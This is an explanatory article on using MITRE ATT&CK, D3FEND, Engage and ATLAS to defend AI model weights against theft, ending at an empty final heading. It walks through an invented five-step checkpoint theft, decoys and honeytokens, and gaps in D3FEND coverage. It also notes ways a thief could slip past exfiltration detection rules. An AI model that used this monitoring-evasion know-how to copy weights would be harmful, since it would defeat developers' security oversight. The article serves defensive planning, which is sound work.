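# MITRE D3FEND and MITRE Engage: defence and deception against the theft of AI model weights

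## What are ATT&CK, D3FEND and Engage, and what counts as a decoy?

ATT&CK, D3FEND and Engage are public reference works on computer security published by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do when they break into a network and move around inside it. D3FEND catalogues techniques for defending a network. Engage is a method for planning deception, such as planting false systems, files and passwords so that an intruder triggers an alarm or wastes effort on them. AI companies can use the same vocabulary to plan how to stop some very capable intruders who would like to copy their model weights, though MITRE wrote none of the three for AI companies in particular.

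### What a thief gets from one file

A stored large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly using enormous amounts of data. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

The argument for guarding checkpoints above almost everything else is that stealing and running a model costs far less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research, and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network. RAND put the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture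 from the structure of the weights. The figures are old and the models obsolete, but the gap in cost remains. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had already got out, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the techniques and know-how that produced them, which sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Someone who copies the weights gets the current model and perhaps some hints about how it was made, but not the ability to train its successor. This difference also helps the defender, because weights are a discrete object that a developer can keep in a few known places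 and watch.

An invented case makes the problem concrete. A developer keeps a checkpoint of one trillion parameters in cloud storage. Each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is 2 terabytes. An intruder has stolen a researcher's cloud session, the digital token that shows the cloud provider that the researcher has already logged in. With it, the intruder

1. searches the researcher's files for secrets such as passwords and keys,
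2. uses a key found there,
3. lists what is in the storage,
4. copies the checkpoint, and
5. sends the copy out of the developer's network.

Over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, the last step would take about four and a half hours. RAND named the size of frontier models as one reason their theft is easier to monitor or prevent than other thefts. But the intruder does not touch the weights until step 4, and the first three steps can look like a researcher's ordinary work.

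### What attackers do: ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK classifies attackers' observed behaviour by tactic and technique. A tactic is a goal, such as obtaining passwords or getting data out. A technique is a way to reach that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of version 20 that covers company networks and cloud services has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Many older texts list 14 tactics because they predate April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026, for that month).

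Step 1 of the example has its own entry, MITRE's *Credentials In Files*, which describes attackers who search a machine or a shared drive for credentials, meaning passwords, keys or anything else that proves identity to a computer. People leave these in notes to themselves, configuration files and source code. The entry is a sub-technique of Unsecured Credentials. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, from a version of the catalogue for Amazon's cloud, places that technique under the tactic Credential Access. ATT&CK entries also list cases, and MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), the entry for the parent technique, now includes a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers had help from AI. The later steps of the example fall under other tactics: listing the storage is Discovery, copying the file is Collection, and sending it out is Exfiltration.

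ATT&CK records behaviour that someone has caught and reported, so its coverage is weakest for the most skilled attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

ATLAS is a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK and built it from real attacks and from demonstrations by researchers and security teams. MITRE (2020) lists AI Model Access as one of the ATLAS tactics, defined as the goal of gaining some level of access to a model.

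### Which defences apply, and how to plan a deception

MITRE develops D3FEND with funding from the US National Security Agency. D3FEND adds a standard vocabulary of defensive techniques and links each technique to relevant attacks through the files, credentials and other things that both act on. Engage adds a process for deciding what a deception should achieve, what the intruder must see for it to work, and what the defender will do next.

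Schiavone's article for MITRE, *MITRE'S D3FEND Connects the Cyber Community to Counter Threats*, describes ATT&CK and D3FEND as a pair, one covering adversary behaviour and the other the measures that counter it. The pair now covers AI systems too, as MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* records the addition of techniques from ATLAS. In the example, a security team would look up step 1 in ATT&CK to learn how intruders hunt for keys. It would then use D3FEND to find possible measures for dealing with keys in files, one of which is to plant a false key. Engage would help the team decide whether the false key is meant to raise an alarm, reveal who the intruder is, or waste the intruder's time.

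MITRE calls this last kind of work adversary engagement. *What is AE* (2022) defines it as a combination of denial and deception that raises the cost and lowers the value of an attacker's operation. Denial means preventing or impairing what the attacker is trying to do. Deception means showing the attacker false things while hiding true ones that would expose the deception. MITRE presents both as additions to ordinary security. Eidson's reasoning in *MITRE Engage* is that break-ins are often inevitable, so the defender should ensure that "compromise does not mean loss".

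Eidson overstates the protection deception gives by claiming that an attacker has to be right only once to beat traditional defences, but that a single mistake is enough for deception to work. An intruder who reaches the real checkpoint without touching anything fake has not made that mistake, and one who sets off an alarm at step 4 may finish step 5 before anybody reads the alert.

### The kinds of decoy

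A decoy is a fake digital object that a defender plants to mislead an attacker. The Aerospace Corporation's *Decoy Artifact*, which reproduces D3FEND's definition, lists fake files, accounts, computers and network segments as examples.

The oldest and best-known kind is the honeypot, a decoy system. In the example it might be a server whose name suggests it runs an unreleased model. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only a few responses, such as a login prompt that records what a visitor types. A high-interaction honeypot is a real machine where an intruder can run commands and copy files while the defender watches. Usage varies, even within MITRE. MITRE's *Key Terms* (2022), the glossary for Engage, uses the word only for the simpler kind, while *Deceive*, the D3FEND page on deception, treats it as a synonym for any decoy environment.

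Several honeypots on a monitored network make a honeynet. D3FEND distinguishes three kinds. An integrated honeynet puts decoys among the machines that staff use every day. A connected honeynet links to the company network without opening full access to a real system, and a standalone honeynet has no link to the company's systems. In the example, an intruder who already holds a researcher's session will probably never come across a standalone honeynet.

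A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as an invented customer in a database. The customer's email address should never receive a message, so if one arrives, somebody has taken the database. A canary credential is a honeytoken in the form of a false key, password or session token, and any attempt to use it triggers a report. A developer could leave one in the researcher's configuration files, where the intruder would find it at step 1 and try it at step 2. MITRE's *Decoy User Credential* recommends tying such a credential to a larger decoy environment, so that an intruder who uses it lands on a monitored decoy. This takes more work, because somebody has to keep the environment up to date and believable.

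Decoy files work similarly. MITRE's *Decoy File* describes, for instance, a spreadsheet of false logins on a monitored system. It also covers altering the file's size, dates, owner and checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) to make it more credible. A decoy checkpoint applies the idea to weights. In the example, it would be a file of about 2 terabytes with a plausible name, in the same storage as the real checkpoint, and the developer would receive an alert if anyone copied or loaded it.

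A beaconing file contacts its owner when someone opens it, wherever the file is at the time. For example, a document can fetch an image from the owner's server, and the request reveals the internet address of the machine that opened it. The file sends nothing if that machine has no outside connection.

Defenders also plant items that lead an intruder in a chosen direction, which MITRE calls breadcrumbs. An example would be a line in a researcher's notes that gives the address of a honeypot. D3FEND also lists decoy personas, which are invented people with an online presence.

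Attackers know that defenders use decoys, and careful ones test for them. This testing is called fingerprinting, and it looks for signs such as a server that answers too few commands or a directory that nobody has changed in a year. MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022) concedes that honeypots have often been unrealistic, general-purpose and easy to recognise.

### Why touching a decoy means something

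All these devices rely on legitimate users having no reason to touch them. MITRE's guide gives the example of a company that fears an insider will steal its research. The company puts directories of fake test results in the chief executive's private SharePoint, where a snooper would look. Anyone in the company can open them, but nobody has a business need to, so any activity there "warrants a review".

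Alarms on real files are harder to interpret than alarms on a canary credential. Researchers list cloud storage many times a day, so defenders who set an alarm on step 3 of the example would have to pick out the intruder's listing from thousands of legitimate ones. Legitimate activity rarely or never sets off an alarm on a canary credential.

"Very little" is the more accurate claim, because a curious employee may open a directory with an interesting name, and a backup program that reads every file will also read the decoys. MITRE's wording is suitably modest, calling only for a review. A decoy key gives a stronger signal than a decoy file, because people and programs can open a file by accident, but somebody has to take a key and try it. Contact with a decoy is evidence of an intruder, but a lack of contact doesn't rule one out, since the intruder may have gone elsewhere.

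### RAND's attacker and security levels

How useful a decoy is depends on who the intruder is. *Securing AI Model Weights* grades intruders by five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both definitions unchanged, though they now write WSL instead of SL when the security levels apply to weights.

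| Attacker level | Typical attackers | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
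| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A system at a given security level can likely thwart the attackers in its row. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by those attackers. Each level includes the protections of those below it, and honeypots first appear in the benchmark for SL3.

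The scale simplifies expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people and describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. OC3 is an awkward category because it combines outside gangs that have money and equipment with employees who may have neither but already have access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The difference matters a lot for decoys, because an insider may know which directories are real, while an outsider has to guess.

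The intruder in the example could come from any row. In their work on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts thought attackers at every level, including OC1, could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. An amateur with a stolen session might get through all five steps at a careless company. An OC4 team could follow the same route, but it would have the time and staff to check each key before using it, and other ways in if the key looked suspicious.

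## How does D3FEND connect a defence to an attack?

D3FEND links attacks to defences through the things both act on, so software can infer that a defence may be relevant to an attack even if nobody at MITRE has considered that pair. This makes candidate defences easy to find, but it doesn't show how well they work.

### Why MITRE started from patents

Security companies tend to describe their products by the threats they stop. In D3FEND's founding paper, *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (2021), Kaloroumakis and Smith argued that buyers also need to know how a product deals with each threat and under what circumstances it would work. The market had more than 5,000 companies, and in their experience white papers and marketing material did not explain the engineering in enough detail.

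They turned to patents instead, since an inventor who wants legal protection has to describe how the invention works. Their team reviewed more than 500 cybersecurity patents. Kaloroumakis and Smith acknowledge that owners leave 40% of patented US inventions unused, and that applicants often pick their citations to make an idea look new. An entry in D3FEND therefore shows that somebody has described a technique, but not that it works or that anyone sells it.

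At first the team tried to answer a list of questions about each patent, such as what data the technology takes in and how someone could bypass it. This took too long, and many patents did not contain the answers. But the team noticed that the type of input data was a good guide to how a technology worked, so they built a separate vocabulary of inputs, which they called digital artifacts.

One example is a technique named Process Code Segment Verification. When a program starts, the computer loads its machine code into memory, where an attacker may be able to alter it without touching the file on disk. Several vendors had found ways to check the code in memory against a trusted version, some with software on the protected machine and others through the compiler, which turns source code into a program. Once the technique has a name, a buyer can ask every vendor the same questions, such as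 where the trusted version is stored and what happens if the check fails.

### Artifacts, relations and tactics

D3FEND is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations from which software can draw inferences. Its classes include attack techniques, defensive techniques and digital artifacts. MITRE imports the attack techniques from ATT&CK and similar catalogues. The relations are mostly verbs, such as *produces*, *reads* and *blocks*. MITRE writes the ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard that other software can read.

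Kaloroumakis and Smith define a digital artifact as a digital object that an attacker or defender interacts with in any way, even if the defender cannot see the object. D3FEND includes strong password policies because they change how an organisation configures its systems, but it excludes staff training because training acts on people. Someone who relied on D3FEND alone would therefore miss a common defence against phishing. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework*, the documentation for a commercial product that uses D3FEND, puts the number of artifact types at over 800.

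Artifacts form a hierarchy from the general to the specific. In one branch, files are at the top, configuration files are below them, and the configuration file of a background service on a Linux machine is further down. A user can ask which defences apply to files in general, or only to that narrow type.

Defensive techniques also have a hierarchy, with broad goals called tactics at the top. The founding paper named five tactics (Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive and Evict). MITRE added Model in October 2022 and Restore in October 2023. The table gives one technique for each tactic, applied to the stolen session and key from the invented theft. Several examples are top-level techniques from a machine-readable copy of D3FEND published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

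| Tactic | What the defender does | Example technique | In the invented theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Works out what systems exist and how they connect | Asset Inventory | List the machines that hold keys |
| Harden | Makes an attack more difficult in advance | Credential Hardening | Make keys expire quickly |
| Detect | Looks for signs of an attack | User Behavior Analysis | Flag a session that behaves unlike the researcher |
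| Isolate | Puts barriers around digital artifacts | Network Isolation | Block outside connections to the storage |
| Deceive | Draws the attacker into a place the defender watches or controls | Decoy User Credential | Plant a false key |
| Evict | Removes the attacker's foothold | Credential Eviction | Revoke the session and the key |
| Restore | Returns systems to a better state | Reissue Credential | Give the researcher new credentials |

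Kaloroumakis and Smith point out that the tactics imply a rough order. A defender cannot evict an intruder without first detecting them, and ideally hardens the system before anyone breaks in.

### One link, relation by relation

*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) works through a link that involves malware contacting its attacker. Malware on a company's server often needs instructions from a machine the attacker controls. If it always contacted the same internet address, the defender could block that address. ATT&CK's Dynamic Resolution entry covers attackers who avoid this by changing the address and having the malware look up the current one. The lookup uses DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses.

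The link has two recorded parts and a conclusion:

1. Dynamic Resolution *produces* Outbound Internet DNS Lookup Traffic.
2. DNS Denylisting *blocks* Outbound Internet DNS Lookup Traffic.
3. DNS Denylisting may therefore counter Dynamic Resolution.

The first two statements have no technique in common, so a specialist in attacks could write one and a specialist in defences the other, and software would still infer the third.

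SPARQL is the standard language for questions of this kind. A simplified query for defences against Dynamic Resolution, which has the number T1568 in ATT&CK, looks like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?defence ?artifact WHERE {
  d3f:T1568   ?attackVerb       ?artifact .
  ?defence    ?defenceVerb      ?artifact .
  ?artifact   rdfs:subClassOf*  d3f:DigitalArtifact .
  ?defence    rdfs:subClassOf*  d3f:DefensiveTechnique .
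}
```

The first line after the opening matches anything that Dynamic Resolution acts on, and the next matches anything else that acts on the same thing. The last two lines keep only the matches in which a defensive technique acts on a digital artifact. DNS Denylisting meets these conditions. A fuller query would also use the hierarchy of artifacts, so that a defence for all files could match an attack on configuration files.

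*ISADM* (2025), a method for predicting how someone might attack a system, applies the same reasoning to emails with malicious attachments. The resulting links carry labels such as "may-detect", "may-isolate" and "may-evict", which mean only that a defence could have that effect.

Linking attacks to defences through artifacts saves a lot of work. Matching 700 attack techniques with 200 defences by hand would mean judging 140,000 pairs. With artifacts, MITRE needs only 900 descriptions, one for each attack technique and defence, and a new attack technique needs just one more. But a mistake in one description can produce wrong links to many techniques at once.

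### What the Deceive tactic contains

MITRE lists 11 techniques under Deceive. Two are general, Decoy Environment and Decoy Object, and the other nine are more specific versions of them.

| General technique | Specific technique | What the defender sets up |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy Environment | Integrated Honeynet | Decoys among the systems that staff use |
| Decoy Environment | Connected Honeynet | Decoys linked to the company network, without full access to a real system |
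| Decoy Environment | Standalone Honeynet | Decoys with no connection to the company's systems |
| Decoy Object | Decoy File | A false document, program, configuration file or other file |
| Decoy Object | Decoy User Credential | A false username and password or similar |
| Decoy Object | Decoy Session Token | A false token of the kind that keeps a user logged in |
| Decoy Object | Decoy Network Resource | A false shared folder, web server or similar service |
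| Decoy Object | Decoy Persona | A fake online identity |
| Decoy Object | Decoy Public Release | Published material that misleads attackers |

Some of the artifacts linked to these techniques are much broader than others. MITRE links Decoy File to File, the most general class in its hierarchy of files, and Decoy User Credential to Credential. It links Decoy Environment and the three honeynets to the all-purpose class Decoy Artifact.

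Some entries also contain practical advice. MITRE's *Decoy Network Resource* recommends a strategy for placing decoys and warns that attackers could overwhelm them with traffic. One of its examples is the tarpit, which watches internet addresses that the organisation owns but has not assigned to any machine, so nobody has a normal reason to contact them. The entry for decoy credentials is less detailed. The only forms of credential it lists are usernames and passwords, for a single machine or a company domain. A false cloud key, which the intruder in the example would look for, fits the definition, but a developer would have to work out the details elsewhere.

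Decoys also show how loose the inferred links can be. MITRE's *Decoy Object*, in a version that predates ATT&CK's reorganisation of April 2026, has more than 70 entries for related attack techniques across 11 tactics, with some techniques repeated. The entry for Unsecured Credentials makes sense, because an intruder who searches for passwords may well find a false one. Another entry is Rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and it's hard to see how a planted password would do much about that. MITRE labels the whole list "inferred, experimental" and expects it to improve as D3FEND grows.

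### What a link does not tell the defender

A link between a defence and an attack in D3FEND is a reason to consider the defence, but it isn't enough to justify buying it. In a blog post for the security company Blue Hexagon, Das explains that MITRE did not intend D3FEND to rank or prescribe countermeasures, or to describe how effective they are.

A defence that shares an artifact with an attack may still make no sense against it. Huang and colleagues therefore add their own rule, which sorts attacks by whether they alter, create, exploit or remove an artifact. Restoring a file is sensible if the attacker altered or deleted it, but restoring a malicious connection that the attacker created would help the attacker. Blocking access to a file is no use once the attacker has removed it. The rule excludes some absurd pairs, but Huang and colleagues stress that even a compatible defence may fail,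 depending on how it is implemented and what else is happening in the network.

Attacks also vary within a single technique. For example, an attack on Pluggable Authentication Modules, the components that check logins on Linux and similar systems, always modifies the login service, but only some versions also modify an operating system configuration file. D3FEND marks such optional relations with the prefix "may-". A defence that removes the altered configuration file does nothing against versions that never modify it, so a team that counts a technique as covered may be protected against only some versions of it.

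The same example gives four possible responses to a version that does alter the file: filtering programs' requests to the operating system, ending the malicious process, removing the file, or rebooting the machine. Huang and colleagues think experts would probably rank them in that order, but this ranking is their own judgement and isn't in D3FEND. Their scheme puts ending a process and rebooting in the same class because both act on the same artifacts in the same way, although a reboot interrupts everyone using the machine.

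D3FEND also leaves out the details a defender needs to act, such as which internet address to block. Huang and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because such details depend on each organisation's systems. They demonstrated two responses on one infected part of a small test system, and did not measure how well their overall method performs.

Anyone who wants priorities has to bring in other information. Aksadi (2025), in *A Decision Support System for Optimal Security Posture via Defensive Measures Prioritization*, a master's thesis, scores each D3FEND technique on several dimensions, such as how important the threatened systems are and what recent intelligence suggests about attackers. The system then combines the scores as a weighted sum:

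total score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The user chooses the ranking weights, so two companies could get different rankings from the same links. Aksadi tried the system on ransomware and on attacks against a demonstration online shop, and found that its recommendations changed with the scenario but still included basic protections. This is a reasonable check on the software, but it can't show that the top-ranked defences would stop more attacks. It would be useful for experts to review a random sample of D3FEND's links and judge how many are sound.

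### Criticism and corrections

*Boosting D3FEND*, by Oliveira, Engelberg and colleagues, compares the ontology with a reference model of security engineering and finds missing concepts, terms with more than one meaning, and too few constraints on how classes can relate. Huang and colleagues note that the verb *encrypts*, for example, can describe an attacker who locks a victim's files for ransom or a defender who protects those files from theft. Software given only the verb and the artifact can't tell these two uses apart, although a person easily can.

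This criticism matters less to someone browsing for ideas than to someone who wants software to choose a response automatically. MITRE drew a similar distinction in *D3FEND* (2023), a blog post on the plans for version 1.0, which said that alignment with a formal "upper ontology" was not crucial for most users but was essential for broader applications. An upper ontology defines very general notions, such as object and event, so that more specialised vocabularies fit together. MITRE wanted D3FEND to be compatible with two of these, including the Unified Foundational Ontology, which underlies the critique by Oliveira and colleagues. It later reported that version 1.0 had met this goal.

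That and some technical changes, which address parts of the complaint, are the closest MITRE has come to an answer. In March 2026, for instance, MITRE declared D3FEND's core classes disjoint, so nothing can belong to two of them at once. Software can use this type of constraint to catch contradictions.

MITRE's change log also records errors in the links themselves. A release in January 2023 removed some spurious and redundant mappings, and corrected a badly specified relation for *accesses* that had led software to faulty conclusions. About six months earlier, MITRE had described more precisely what attackers act on when they guess passwords by brute force. That change alone linked Strong Password Policy to several attacks that it had previously missed.

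MITRE also keeps some mappings that its staff made by hand. One of them, *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings*, connects D3FEND to ATT&CK's general advice on reducing risk. Comments beside the entries mark gaps, including user training, which is outside D3FEND's scope, and vulnerability scanning, which MITRE left for a future release. These comments show readers where a person thought the match was poor, and an inferred list doesn't have them.

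### Versions and tools

NSA (2021) announced the first public version of D3FEND on 22 June 2021. The NSA funded the research to improve the security of US national security systems, the Department of Defense and its contractors. MITRE kept D3FEND in beta for three and a half years, and it tripled in size in that time, according to MITRE (2025). Two offices in the Department of Defense joined the NSA as funders.

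Version 1.0 came out on 20 December 2024. MITRE's *D3FEND 1.0 General Availability* (2024) presents the main addition as D3FEND CAD, a drawing tool for people who do not write their own software. A user places an attack, an artifact or a defence on a canvas, chooses its D3FEND class, and right-clicks to see what the ontology links to it. The results depend on the class chosen, so someone who labels a cloud key as a general file will get suggestions for files. Since August 2025 the tool has also accepted SPARQL queries. Other tools in MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* pick out attack techniques from a written report and suggest countermeasures, which could save an analyst some searching after an incident.

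In December 2025 MITRE (2025) extended D3FEND to operational technology, the controllers, sensors and other equipment that run physical processes in places like factories and power stations. That month's ontology release added the ATLAS techniques. Much of the work since then has concerned spacecraft. The newest ontology release, version 1.6.0 from 31 August 2026, mainly updates the links to a catalogue of attacks on space systems. MITRE had moved D3FEND to version 19 of ATT&CK a month earlier, so D3FEND was again one version behind when ATT&CK reached version 20 in October.

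## What does D3FEND say about protecting model weights, and what does it leave out?

D3FEND links attacks to artifacts for four of the five steps in the invented theft, but not for step 4, where the intruder copies the checkpoint. D3FEND also includes the attacks on AI systems from ATLAS, but at least a dozen of those have no artifact links, so software can't infer any defences against them. A developer can still get a good list of countermeasures from D3FEND, but has to do much of the matching by hand.

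### The five steps of the theft

For each step, the table gives the ATT&CK technique, the artifacts that fit best and the most useful countermeasures. The last column shows whether MITRE has linked the attack to any artifact. Some countermeasures come from MITRE's manual mapping or its general list of techniques, because the inferred links don't always lead to the best choice.

| Step | ATT&CK technique | Best-fitting artifact | Most useful countermeasures | Artifact links? |
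|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for secrets | Credentials In Files | Configuration File, Credential | Credential Scrubbing, Local File Permissions, Decoy User Credential | Yes |
| 2. Use a key | Valid Accounts | Cloud User Account | Credential Hardening, User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis | Yes |
| 3. List the storage | Cloud Storage Object Discovery | Cloud Storage, Cloud User Account | User Account Permissions, Resource Access Pattern Analysis | Yes |
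| 4. Copy the checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage | Cloud Storage, File | Access Mediation, File Encryption, User Data Transfer Analysis | No |
| 5. Send it out | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage, or Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Outbound Internet Network Traffic | Outbound Traffic Filtering, Network Isolation | Yes |

At step 1, Credential Scrubbing removes passwords and keys from source code, which leaves the intruder less to find. MITRE also recommends watching for unusual programs that read command histories or private key files.

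For step 2, MITRE links Valid Accounts to the artifact User Account, and from there to Agent Authentication, a general term for checking who or what is logging in. The best-known version, multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code from a phone), would do little here. The intruder has taken over a session that is already logged in, and many keys are for programs that can't answer a phone prompt. Keys that expire within an hour would help more.

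The defence at step 5 depends on how the data leaves. MITRE's *Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* covers uploads to an outside storage service, while *Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol* covers attackers who send data by a different protocol from the one they use to control their malware. Filtering outbound traffic can help with both. An insider might instead carry the file out on a removable drive, which MITRE lists as *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*. The natural countermeasure is *IO Port Restriction*, which limits what people can plug into a machine.

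An intruder with an account at the same cloud provider may also be able to copy the checkpoint directly into that account, which ATT&CK calls Transfer Data to Cloud Account. The copy would bypass the developer's network, so the developer's firewall couldn't block it, and it could take much less than four and a half hours. To prevent such transfers, the developer would have to forbid copies to outside accounts in the cloud provider's settings.

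### Why step 4 has no inferred defences

MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage*, the D3FEND page for step 4, carries the notice "no artifacts defined on this offensive technique (yet)". D3FEND does have an artifact for cloud storage, but MITRE's *Cloud Storage* shows no direct neighbours for it, so the artifact has no link to a defence either.

In March 2026, MITRE added D3FEND links for attacks that tamper with cloud machines, disk snapshots, firewalls and logs. D3FEND therefore has links to start from if an intruder steals a checkpoint by taking a disk snapshot, but none if the intruder copies the same file out of a storage service.

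For this step, the ATT&CK entry *Data from Cloud Storage* recommends temporary access tokens instead of permanent credentials. That advice belongs to a general mitigation, User Account Management, which MITRE maps by hand to three D3FEND techniques: Local File Permissions, System Call Filtering and System Configuration Permissions. None of the three covers issuing temporary tokens. They make sense on an ordinary computer, but a cloud storage customer can't filter system calls on the provider's machines.

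File Encryption is a better match, but cloud providers normally encrypt stored files automatically and decrypt them for anyone whose credentials allow reading, so an intruder with such credentials gets a readable checkpoint. Encryption would stop step 4 only if using the decryption key required a separate permission that the intruder didn't have.

ATT&CK also includes a method for detecting the theft. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (2025) describes a rule that looks for a new user or role suddenly reading many stored objects, followed by an unusual volume of data going to outside addresses. The time between the two events is adjustable, for example to 10 minutes. At one gigabit per second, 75 gigabytes would leave in that time, which is less than 4% of the checkpoint, so an immediate response could keep most of it from leaving. However, the intruder in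 the example is using existing credentials and the checkpoint is a single file, so a rule that waits for a new role, or that counts files instead of bytes, could easily miss this theft. An intruder could also copy the checkpoint to another folder and wait a day before sending it out.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, gives more specific guidance for some cloud products. For step 1, its *T1552 Unsecured Credentials Mappings* notes that Amazon's Secrets Manager helps protect credentials stored in applications and configuration files, but not those that a user types in. It also rates Amazon's key management service as giving only minimal protection. These ratings are more useful to a team choosing settings than a D3FEND link with no score.

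### Cutting the inferred list to a usable one

MITRE's *D3FEND Ontology Resources* offers all the inferred links as files that can be opened in a spreadsheet or read by a program. The files need a lot of trimming. For example, MITRE's raw output for Credentials from Password Stores, a technique closely related to step 1, is more than 900,000 characters long.

Much of that length is repetition, because each row combines an attack technique with one of the attacker's goals, an artifact and any matching defence. The first 21 rows list the same seven combinations of verb and artifact three times, under the goals of Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion and Initial Access. Those rows contain only five different artifacts and no defences.

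A team could reduce the list in four passes:

1. **Delete rows without a defence.** These have nothing in the column `def_tech_label`.
2. **Discard what does not fit the platform.** One of the five artifacts is the macOS Keychain, Apple's password store, which is irrelevant to a key in cloud storage. It would still matter for the researcher's laptop if that is a Mac.
3. **Merge duplicates.** Keep one row for each defensive technique, whatever the verb or the attacker's goal. If both a general technique and a specific version of it remain, keep the one that somebody could actually set up. Resource Access Pattern Analysis, which looks for unusual use of files and services, applies to steps 3 and 4 but is only one piece of work.
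4. **Rank by the step interrupted.** This has to be a judgement.

Measures that block the intruder are most valuable at steps 4 and 5, because every thief has to copy the weights and get them out, while a key in a researcher's files is only one of many ways to reach the weights. Measures that raise an alarm are most valuable at steps 1 to 3, because they give the developer time to revoke the session before any weights leave.

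Applied to the invented theft, that rule gives a list short enough for a small team to work through:

1. Stop ordinary research accounts from reading the full checkpoint, except for a limited time when someone needs it (Access Mediation, step 4).
2. Let the storage send data only to approved destinations (Outbound Traffic Filtering, step 5).
3. Plant a false key that raises an alert (Decoy User Credential, steps 1 and 2).
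4. Flag an account that lists storage it has never used before (Resource Access Pattern Analysis, step 3).
5. Make real keys expire quickly (Credential Hardening, step 2).
6. Remove keys from source code (Credential Scrubbing, step 1).

The order depends on the company. For example, if hundreds of researchers needed the full checkpoint every day, the first measure would block very little and the second would matter more.

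### Training and serving clusters

Weights also exist outside storage, in training clusters, which save checkpoints periodically and reload them after a crash. Training jobs run under service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people and need access to the checkpoints. An intruder who can submit a job may therefore get the weights without finding a key. The most useful D3FEND techniques here are User Account Permissions, to limit each job to its own checkpoints, and Network Isolation, to stop training machines from opening connections to the internet.

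A serving cluster runs the finished model for customers. The weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, and a program called an inference server receives prompts and returns the model's output. Suppose an intruder breaks into this program, reads the weights and sends them out disguised as ordinary responses.

| Stage | ATT&CK technique | Closest artifact | Useful countermeasures |
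|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the inference server | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Web Application Server | Software Update, Application Hardening |
| Read the weights | Data from Local System | Graphics Processing Unit | Hardware-based Process Isolation |
| Send them out as responses | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | Outbound Internet Encrypted Web Traffic | Network Traffic Analysis, User Data Transfer Analysis |

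The techniques in the second and third rows offer limited protection. Hardware-based Process Isolation uses the processor to separate programs' memory, so it could keep an intruder in a neighbouring program away from the weights. It won't help if the intruder controls the inference server, which needs the weights to run the model. Filtering traffic by destination is difficult because paying customers may be anywhere in the world, so the amount of data leaving is a better signal of theft.

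### What D3FEND holds from ATLAS

D3FEND has included ATLAS techniques since version 1.3.0, which imported ATLAS version 5.1.1. In July 2026, D3FEND version 1.5.0 moved to ATLAS v2026.06, and MITRE extended the D3FEND website's search and inference features to ATLAS. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has since reached version 2026.07.

However, the website cannot infer countermeasures for a technique that has no artifact links. The closest ATLAS entry to step 4 is MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection*, which covers attackers who gather models and datasets. It has a name, a definition and the same notice about missing artifacts as the ATT&CK technique. A security team that looks up the copying of a checkpoint in either catalogue will therefore find no inferred countermeasures.

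MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* has no links either. It covers leaks of training data and also a kind of model theft that differs from the one in the serving example. Here, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The notice also appears in *Manipulate AI Model*, *Poison Training Data*, *Publish Poisoned Models*, *Evade AI Model* and at least six other ATLAS entries. Some ATLAS techniques outside this group may have links, but MITRE's change log records only imports for ATLAS, while for attacks on industrial equipment and spacecraft it also records added artifact links.

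ATT&CK and ATLAS define the unsecured credentials technique in almost the same words, but MITRE links only the ATT&CK version to artifacts. A team can get around this by looking up the ATT&CK version, and software could do the same if D3FEND recorded that the two were equivalent. This works for ordinary break-ins at AI companies, but it's much harder for techniques like poisoning training data, which have no close equivalent in ATT&CK.

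### Weights, training jobs and model registries

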